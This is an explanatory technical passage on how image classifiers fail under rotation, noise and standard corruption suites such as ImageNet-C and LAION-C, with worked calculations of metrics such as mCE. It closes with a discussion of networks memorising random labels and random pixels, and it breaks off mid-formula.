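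Researchers compared a ResNet-50 with a convolutional network that was deeper and three times as wide, training both on datasets of about 1 million to 13 million images. To measure sensitivity to rotation, they divided the accuracy at each angle by the accuracy at the best angle, so a network unaffected by rotation would score 1 at every angle. As the training set grew, the scores became more even across angles, especially in the larger network. Sensitivity to size and position also fell.

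A higher ratio of worst-angle to best-angle accuracy means a smaller relative loss, but not necessarily a smaller gap. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% at the best angle and from 40% to 60% at the worst, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.75, but the gap is still 20 percentage points. The raw accuracies are needed to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

Two years later, Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 networks, including vision transformers, on computer-generated images of 17 three-dimensional objects. They turned each object about one of three axes and showed it against two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one. Turning an object about the axis that points at the camera rotates its outline within the picture, while turning it about either of the other two brings different sides into view.

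Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower on unusual poses than on objects within 10 degrees of upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. No type of architecture solved the problem. The researchers kept only objects that a ResNet-50 classified with over 90% accuracy when nearly upright, which probably widened the gap somewhat, at least for similar networks.

A large convolutional network trained with the Noisy Student method on 300 million images had the smallest drop. Its training included rotated copies. SWAG models were trained on 3.6 billion images without rotated copies and did not do better, so the amount of data is only part of the explanation. The Noisy Student networks were very robust when the whole image was rotated, but less so when only the object turned. Training on rotated images seems to transfer only partly to unfamiliar views of an object.

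Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, which suggests that they used the background as a clue. The best networks did better when the background rotated with the object. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between an upright scene and a tilted object made these networks less accurate.

For most networks, accuracy on objects both rotated and rescaled was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of rescaled ones would be right on about 56% of objects with both changes. The two changes together lowered measured accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points.

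Real recordings were easier to classify than the generated images. Average accuracy on videos made by people walking around everyday objects was 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. People who film a chair from all sides seldom turn it upside down, so these videos contain fewer extreme poses.

The comparison with human vision is informal, because the researchers did not test people on the images. They looked through the best network's errors and found some that a person would not make, such as mistaking a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, so part of the measured drop may be unavoidable.

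### How to read a curve of error against angle

A single error rate for rotated images doesn't show the angle at which failure begins. Wu and He (2020), in *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment*, report enough measurements to draw a rough curve. They trained a network on the SVHN house numbers and tested it, without further training, on MNIST digits that were all rotated by the same angle in each test.

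| Rotation | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 15° | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| 30° | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| 45° | 31.4% | 68.7% |
| 60° | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| 75° | 13.4% | 86.6% |
| 90° | 13.9% | 86.1% |

The network mislabels 30% of MNIST digits even when they are upright, because handwriting differs from house numbers. At 30 degrees the error is about 40%, so rotation adds about 10 points.

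The first 15 degrees of rotation add only about one point to the error, probably because many house numbers in street photographs are slightly tilted. The error rises most steeply between 30 and 45 degrees, by almost 29 points. There are no measurements between these two angles, so the rise could be gradual or sudden within that range.

From 60 degrees on, the error is close to the chance level of 90%, so further rotation can hardly increase it. The flat end of the curve therefore doesn't show that 75 and 90 degrees are equally difficult. The images are still readable at 90 degrees, since a version of the network that also trained on rotated digits reached 88% accuracy there.

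Error can rise and then fall as images are rotated through a full circle. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same after half a turn, so error on digits may be lower at 180 degrees than at 90. Accuracy on the objects in unusual poses was also lowest at 90 degrees. Averaging the error over all angles would hide this pattern.

### Checking other explanations

The filled corners of a rotated image are the easiest side effect to rule out. An experimenter can black out everything outside a central circle in both the upright and the rotated photographs. If the rotated ones still cause more errors, the corners are not the whole explanation. Engstrom and colleagues filled empty areas with black in their main tests, but they also show examples of rotations that cause errors when the image is placed on a larger black canvas or its edges are mirrored.

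An experimenter can measure the effect of interpolation blur by rotating an image, rotating it back, and testing the model on the result. The image is upright again, but its pixels have been averaged twice. If the error rises only slightly, blur matters little. The digits curve offers a similar check at 90 degrees, where the error was 86% even though a quarter turn has neither side effect.

The experiment with three-dimensional objects avoids both side effects because a graphics program redraws each object in its new pose, in front of an undamaged background. Accuracy still fell on the new poses.

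When rotation can make labels ambiguous, the error should be reported for each class. On digits, the simplest check is to leave out the 6s and 9s and see whether the curve changes. These make up only about a fifth of the digits, so they alone could not produce an error of 86%. Photographs have no such short list of ambiguous classes, so the experimenter has to ask people to label the rotated images.

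The remaining explanation is that the network prefers upright readings because they are usually correct. Suppose that 6s and 9s are equally common, that each looks exactly like the other when inverted, and that one digit in 1,000 is upside down. A shape that looks like a 9 is then a 9 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Answering "9" is the best choice in ordinary use, but a classifier that does so gets every 6 wrong when all the digits are upside down. The same reasoning applies to a photograph in which the blue area at the top is more likely to be sky than water.

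To estimate how useful this preference is, an experimenter can train a second network on rotated copies and compare the two on upright images. If the second network does worse, orientation was probably a useful clue, although the harder training task may also have taken up some of the network's capacity. Engstrom and colleagues report that training with random rotations and shifts sometimes reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

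### Rotated MNIST as a benchmark for unseen domains

In the standard rotated MNIST dataset, each digit is rotated by its own angle. The same name is also used for a test of domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains and is tested on another whose images it has not seen. Each domain contains digits rotated by one fixed angle, usually 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. The experimenter trains the model on five of these angles, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until every angle has been tested.

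*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports an average accuracy of about 98% for plain training, which pools the five domains and minimises the average error. The specialised methods in the comparison scored almost the same. With so little room for improvement, the benchmark can hardly show which method is better.

The task is much easier than the one in the house-number experiment because the training data already show digits at several angles. If the target is 30 degrees, the training data include digits at 15 and 45. Only the targets at 0 and 75 degrees fall outside the range of training angles.

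Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, made the test harder by adding colour. Their model has to decide whether a digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. They built the data in four steps:

1. A program flips a random quarter of the labels.
2. It rotates the digits in each domain by a multiple of 45 degrees.
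3. It gives each digit one of two colours according to its flipped or unflipped label.
4. It reverses that colour for some of the digits, with a probability that differs between domains.

In a domain where the program reverses no colours, colour predicts the label perfectly, while the digit's shape predicts it only 75% of the time. Training on such data strongly favours using colour. The target consists of upright digits whose colour is unrelated to the label, so colour no longer helps. Both 6 and 9 belong to the upper group, so the usual ambiguity between them doesn't matter.

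The researchers increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 but kept the total number of training images fixed. Their baseline, CORAL, trains a network to produce similar internal features in all domains. CORAL's mildest version peaked at 71.96% accuracy and ended at 69.38% with 17 domains, while the strongest fell from 67.69% to 59.78%. Their own method, which aligns features only within groups of domains, peaked at 75.31% and ended at 73.45%.

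Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, no model's expected accuracy on the target can exceed 75%. The best result is 0.31 points above this limit, probably by luck. The results support the claim that forcing features to match across many different domains can do harm. They are weaker evidence about rotation alone, because colour and angle both became more varied as the researchers added domains. Repeating the test with the same colour rule in every domain would isolate the effect of the angle.

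### Naming the angle and recognising the object

Recent tests of multimodal models, which accept both images and text, often measure whether the models can identify the rotation instead. In *RotBench* (2025), Niu, Cho and colleagues asked such models whether an image had been rotated 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The smaller of their two test sets has 50 photographs, each shown in all four orientations. The table gives the accuracy without special prompting.

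| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The high scores at 0 degrees are weak evidence on their own, because a model that always answered "upright" would score 100% there. The scores at 90 and 270 degrees are more informative. A model that detected that an image was sideways but picked the direction at random would average 50% across the two, as GPT-5 did. The human scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded images that two or more of their three judges got wrong.

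A simpler test supports the idea that the difficulty lies in telling which way an image was turned. The researchers showed GPT-4o only sideways images and asked whether each had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 images turned counter-clockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answer hardly depended on the image. GPT-5 did better on this test but still made errors on the main one.

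After further training on 1,000 other photographs, Qwen recognised about 80% of upside-down images, but its accuracy at 90 degrees rose whenever its accuracy at 270 degrees fell, and vice versa.

A voting method did better for GPT-4o. The program rotates the input by each of the four angles, asks the model about every copy, subtracts the added rotation from each answer, and takes the most common result. Two of the four copies are always upright or upside down, the orientations GPT-4o identifies best. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% at 90 degrees and from 21% to 86% at 270, but fell from 87% to 86% at 0 degrees and from 85% to 80% at 180. The images and the model's abilities were therefore enough to get most answers right, even though a single question did not show this.

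None of this measures whether the models still recognise what the photographs show, an ability that can even conflict with identifying the angle. A classifier that gives the same output for an image at every angle is ideal for recognising rotated objects, but its output contains no information about the angle. On *RotBench* it would give the same answer for all four copies of an image and be right on one, for an accuracy of 25%.

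Conversely, a model could correctly report that a picture is upside down and still mistake the tank in it for a shield. To separate the two abilities, an experimenter should ask about both the orientation and the object, using the same images at the same angles. The scores above are from models from 2025 and earlier, so models from 2026 may score higher.

### Building rotation symmetry into the network

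A designer can make the network treat all angles alike instead of relying on training images for this. The simplest version applies every filter in four orientations. On a vertical edge, the edge filter described earlier gives responses of 3, 0, −3 and 0. Rotating the image by a quarter turn shifts the order of these numbers, but their maximum is still 3. A network that preserves this pattern through all its layers and takes the maximum at the end gives the same answer after any quarter turn. Steerable filters extend the idea to finer angles by building each filter from patterns that can be rotated mathematically.

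The benefit is greatest where images have no natural top or bottom. Tissue on a microscope slide can lie at any angle, and a pathologist's diagnosis does not depend on the angle. A symmetric network needs to learn each structure only once, so it can make better use of a small training set. It also handles quarter turns absent from the training data, where an ordinary network might fail.

The same symmetry reduces accuracy where orientation carries meaning. For example, Wang and colleagues built a network invariant to reflections and quarter turns, and it made about twice as many errors on upright MNIST digits as an ordinary network. More training data would not restore the information that this design discards.

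A compromise is to keep the symmetry in the early layers, which detect edges that occur at every angle, and drop it in the later layers, which detect whole objects that usually stand upright. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* describes networks of this kind. They can reuse simple features across angles and still distinguish a 6 from a 9.

Even a perfectly rotation-symmetric network is protected only against rotations of the whole image. When a chair tips over in an upright room, only the chair rotates, and viewing a chair from below reveals surfaces that were hidden before. To handle such changes, the network still depends on the variety of its training images.

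## What does failure on noisy images show?

Rotating an image moves its details but leaves most of them intact, whereas noise hides details, starting with the finest. A classifier that fails on lightly noisy images therefore usually depends on fine detail that people don't need. The failure is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle other kinds of damage, because training a network to tolerate noise can make it worse at classifying foggy images.

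### Why noise hides fine detail first

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each one. Each pattern has a spatial frequency, which is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies make up fine detail, such as fur or grass.

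Independent pixel noise adds the same energy, on average, at every frequency. Let $U_k$ be the wave pattern with frequency $k$, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The strength of this pattern in the noise is

$$N_k = \sum_p U_k(p)\,\sigma\varepsilon_p.$$

The values $\varepsilon_p$ are independent and have variance 1, so the variance of $N_k$ is $\sigma^2 \sum_p U_k(p)^2 = \sigma^2$, whatever the frequency.

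Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A noise level that barely affects broad areas can therefore hide fine texture. Averaging pixels in blocks of 4 by 4, for example, divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, from 0.2 to 0.05. This leaves the appearance of a large grey wall unchanged but removes any texture finer than four pixels.

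### The Fourier experiments

In 2019, Yin, Lopes and colleagues investigated which frequencies image networks depend on, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They first trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. With only low frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30%. Accuracy reached 50% with only high frequencies left, even though people could barely see anything in the images. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of information about the class, but this experiment doesn't show how much of it a network trained on ordinary photographs uses.

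The researchers added one wave pattern at a time to the test images and recorded the error at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, the added pattern typically changed a pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones.

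The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several alterations, averaged over five strengths. The low-pass network receives only the lower frequencies of each image, in both training and testing. AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of altered images. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the test included them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
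|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Training with noise helped most with noise and some kinds of blur, which mainly affect high frequencies. It hurt performance under fog and changed contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports more generally that models biased towards low frequencies do better under high-frequency noise, and vice versa.

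The low-pass filter kept 15 by 15 of the 32 by 32 frequencies, or 22%, so it removed roughly 78% of the noise energy. But it raised accuracy under shot noise by only 7 points, while training with noise raised it by 25. Removing the finest detail from images is therefore not enough to make a network robust to noise, because the noise that remains in the lower frequencies still causes many errors.

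Frequency also fails to explain the results on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. Fog also has a visible structure that random noise lacks, even when the two have the same spectrum.

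### Noise and texture

Many networks rely on texture more than people do, and noise both hides texture and adds one of its own. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* suggests that networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. As the noise grew stronger, the networks in that study put more and more of the images into a few categories. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that under strong noise ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. This pattern fits the texture explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network could favour one category for other reasons.

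Digits have hardly any texture, so a failure on noisy MNIST needs a different explanation. One possible cause is that clipping the noise makes the background brighter. An experimenter can test this by brightening clean digits by the same average amount. If the error stays low, brightness alone is not the cause.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

To compare networks on more than one type of damage, researchers use corruption suites, which are standard collections of altered test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C, along with a smaller version for CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

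- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 test corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions for developing and checking methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, since this would make a network look more robust than it is.

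The summary score compares a network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each corruption $c$, the corruption error of network $f$ is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error at severity $s$. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, and a lower score is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

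Here is an example with made-up errors and only two corruptions.

| | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Network, noise | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 250 |
| AlexNet, noise | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 400 |
| Network, fog | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40% | 150 |
| AlexNet, fog | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70% | 300 |

The corruption errors are 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 150/300 = 50% for fog, so the mCE is 56.25%.

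This network may score well simply because it makes fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every entry. Suppose the clean error is 15% for the network and 40% for AlexNet. The noise ratio becomes (250 − 75)/(400 − 200) = 87.5% and the fog ratio becomes (150 − 75)/(300 − 200) = 75%. The relative mCE is then 81.25%, so most of the network's apparent advantage came from its lower clean error.

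The same happened with real networks. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, while AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. But ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105%, so corruption increased its error slightly more than it increased AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Some other changes did help. For example, ResNet-50's mCE fell to 69.3% when its training data also included photographs repainted in the style of other pictures. This supports the texture explanation, since the repainting makes texture a poor clue to the class.

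The mCE score can hide large differences between networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yin and colleagues, the ordinary network was the baseline, so its mCE was 100% by definition. The network trained on noisy images scored 98%, even though it was 25 percentage points more accurate than the baseline under shot noise and 25 points less accurate under changed contrast.

Training on adversarial examples raised average accuracy on the corrupted images from 77% to 81%, but the mCE was 108%, worse than the baseline, because the mCE averages ratios of error rates. Under changed brightness, the ordinary network's error was 5% and the adversarially trained network's was 13%, a ratio of about 2.6. An 8-point increase in error on an easy corruption can therefore outweigh a larger decrease on a hard one.

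Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, so their noisy images also contain some JPEG damage. Yin and colleagues instead applied the corruptions in memory, without compressing the images. Their CIFAR-10 test included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, but not Gaussian noise or frost. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C.

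### Training on one corruption and testing on another

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training a network on one type of image distortion helps it handle others. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday categories, with a different distortion for each version. People identified distorted photographs from the same categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Each network consistently beat the people on the distortion it was trained on.

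This advantage did not carry over to other types of noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random value within fixed limits to each pixel. The reverse was also true. The researchers then trained networks on eight types of images and left out one of the two types of noise. Accuracy on the missing type was 11 to 14%, compared with 6.25% for chance and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. The noisy images therefore still contained enough information to classify them, and the failure came from what the network had learned.

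Yin and colleagues got a much better result in a similar test on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the other corruptions reached 90% accuracy under impulse noise, compared with 54% for ordinary training. Its training data included two related types of noise, shot and speckle. The earlier test's images were probably also harder, because Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the image. The networks and photographs differed too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

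Similarity between training and test damage may explain both results. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of the distance between the alterations used in training and those used in testing. Networks did better when the two were more alike. They then tested recent training methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and robustness dropped significantly. A method can therefore overfit to a test suite without training on its exact corruptions, if the training alterations resemble them.

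Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tried to transfer robustness from a teacher network to a student network without training the student on corrupted images. They trained the teacher on the 15 standard corruptions, then trained the student on clean images from a more difficult dataset. Both networks processed the same clean images, and a penalty encouraged the student to match the teacher's pattern of similarities, so that two photographs with similar internal features in the teacher would also have similar features in the student.

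They tested the student on the four reserve corruptions. When teachers were trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points. On average, the gain closed 33% of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16% for the next best method. Accuracy on clean images alone fell by 2 to 3 points.

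The test's speckle noise resembles the shot noise in the teacher's training, and its Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. So the results support the claim that robustness can transfer to new image classes, but they are weaker evidence that it extends to unfamiliar corruptions.

Information about a network's confidence may transfer more easily than accuracy. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, corrupt labelled images at several strengths and choose the strength at which the network's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the unlabelled target. They then adjust the network's confidence to match its accuracy on those images, and apply the same adjustment to the target. In one example, an adjustment fitted to pixelated images worked well on elastically stretched ones. The adjustment gives a better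 estimate of how often the network is wrong, but it doesn't change the network's answers.

### Why older suites lose force

A corruption suite measures how a network handles unfamiliar damage only if the network's training images didn't include that kind of damage. This was mostly true for networks trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but huge collections of web images include grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images.

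The LAION-C paper also compared the datasets using internal features from an image network. The distance from the web collection, which is larger when images are less similar, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. Recent models score so similarly on ImageNet-C that it hardly separates them.

This evidence makes familiarity a plausible reason for the high scores, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from familiarity rather than from larger models or better training. To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers could train the same model on two web collections of equal size, one without noisy and compressed images, and compare the results on ImageNet-C.

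### LAION-C and its human comparison

LAION-C uses alterations that are unlikely to occur even on the web. It has six distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
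- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The suite contains more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, so chance accuracy is 6.25%. For comparison, 19 people classified 11,400 images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives average accuracy over all five strengths. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. The ResNet-50 in the table was trained only on ImageNet.

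| | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
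| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

EVA-G's lead over people comes from the last three distortions. On the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images, the best person did better than EVA-G. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, so a model may be guessing the class from what remains of the background. Li and colleagues also think this is likely. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises the object itself.

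To check that the distorted images were still readable, the researchers trained another large model on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The lowest achievable error on vertical lines is therefore probably no higher than about 6%. Accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to only 67.4%, and this test can't show whether the remaining errors come from information lost in the distortion or from the model.

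LAION-C also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two suites (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, they order about 83% of model pairs the same way.

LAION-C can also become outdated. One model has already reached 98.6% on the luminance test, which leaves little room for improvement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better on the other distortions too. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C, but its images are public and could end up in later web collections.

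### What a noise curve can establish

A noise curve gives a model's error at several noise levels. Experimenters can use it to estimate a threshold for one model and one type of noise, such as the level at which the error is halfway between the clean error and chance. For a digit classifier with a clean error of 2% and a chance error of 90%, this is the level at which the error reaches 46%. Experimenters should report the pixel scale and any clipping along with the threshold.

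A low threshold doesn't show that the noise made the images unreadable. As with rotated digits, an experimenter can check whether it did by training a second network on the noisy images.

Accuracy at each severity is more informative than the average. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy in fog was 96%, 95%, 94%, 91% and 74% at the five severities. The average of 90% doesn't show the sharp drop at the highest severity. The ranking of two models can also change as noise increases. If one model has error rates of 5% in light noise and 60% in heavy noise, and another has 10% and 30%, the better choice depends on how noisy the images will be.

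A noise curve can't rank models by general robustness. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, training on noise raised a network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%. The two tests would therefore rank the networks trained with and without noise in opposite orders.

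## What can a network learn from random pixels and random labels?

A large image network can fit random labels on random pixels almost perfectly, but doing so doesn't help it label new examples. The training still changes the network's weights in ways that can speed up later training on other data. Training a network first on a source (pre-training) may therefore help it fit a target sooner, even if the two have no content in common.

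### Fitting meaningless data

Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on the original data and on a copy with random labels. The table shows their results without regularisation (techniques meant to limit overfitting).

| Dataset and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
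| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On CIFAR-10, training error with random labels was zero or nearly zero, and test error was about 90%, the chance level. On ImageNet, the network reproduced more than 95% of the random labels on about 1.28 million photographs, where chance accuracy is 0.1% because there are 1,000 classes.

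The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Regularisation usually did not prevent memorisation. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. However, the small AlexNet with weight decay did not fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

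Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this is about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for one kind of network, but in the experiments ordinary training found such weights for several others.

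### Why random pixels can be faster to fit

The Inception network started to fit random pixels sooner than it fitted random labels on real photographs. This happened both when the researchers shuffled each image's own pixels and when they drew new pixels from a normal distribution. They suggest, but did not test, that random images are easier to separate because they are further from each other than photographs of the same class are.

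A short calculation supports this idea for freshly drawn pixels. If each of the 2,352 values in an image comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, two images are on average about $\sqrt{2 \times 2352}\,\sigma \approx 69\sigma$ apart, with a standard deviation of only about $\sigma$. A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, and the closest pair is probably only about 10% closer than average. Photographs are much less evenly spaced. Two pictures of white aeroplanes against a blue sky can be very similar, yet random labelling gives them different labels 90% of the time. The network then has to make its answer depend on a small difference between them.

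Attri and Guth (2026) confirm in *Memorization in image classification* that networks fit random pixels faster than random labels. They recorded how many times a convolutional network had to process each CIFAR-10 example before it reached 95% training accuracy. As the dataset grows, their fitted curves approach 10.3 presentations per example with true labels, 34.7 with random labels and 29.4 with random pixels. However, random pixels took the widest networks to memorise completely, and training on them was sometimes unstable.

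### Why capacity does not explain generalisation

Classical learning theory explains low test error partly by limited capacity, meaning that a class of models can fit only some of the possible labellings of a dataset. One measure of capacity is the empirical Rademacher complexity. For models that answer +1 or −1, it is

$$\text{Rad} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_h \frac{r_1 h(x_1) + \dots + r_n h(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

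where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are random labels of +1 or −1 for the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $h$ can be any model in the class. The formula takes the model that agrees best with the random labels and averages this agreement over all labellings. If the class contains only the two models that give every image the same answer, the value for 50,000 images is about 0.004. If the class can fit every labelling, the value is 1, the maximum. The experiments suggest a value close to 1 for large networks.

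This makes the usual guarantees useless for such networks, for the following reason:

1. A bound that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the images has the same value for true and random labels.
2. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large.
3. With true labels, the small Inception network's actual gap was about 14 points. A bound of 90 points is correct but doesn't explain why the gap is so small.

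Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced. It doesn't depend on how the labels relate to the images, so the argument applies to it too. The argument doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the final model.

### Patterns before noise

Networks can memorise random labels, but this doesn't show that they also memorise real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared training on real and random data in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the networks classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never. When the inputs were Gaussian noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce if all were equally difficult.

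Real images with random labels gave a result between these two. Some examples were consistently easier than others, which suggests that the network still used patterns shared between images.

The researchers then randomised 20 to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, and fell as the network fitted the random labels. Even at 80%, the labels contain a usable pattern, because 28% of the images have the correct label (20% left unchanged and 8% correct by chance), while each of the other nine classes appears on only 8%. Updates from examples with the correct label tend to reinforce each other, while those from wrong labels partly cancel out. This probably explains why the network learns the real pattern first.

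Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could slow the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. How much a network memorises therefore depends on its training method and data, as well as its size.

Other results qualify the rule that patterns come first:

- *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. A similar order appeared early in training on MNIST when each update used the whole training set.
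- *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on data that included randomly labelled photographs of cats and dogs. With a squared-error loss, some of the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised every random label, so stopping early would have made them worse.

The size of the dataset can also have opposite effects. In the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, networks needed more epochs to memorise larger datasets. Attri and Guth found that the number of epochs fell with the number of examples $n$, following

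$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

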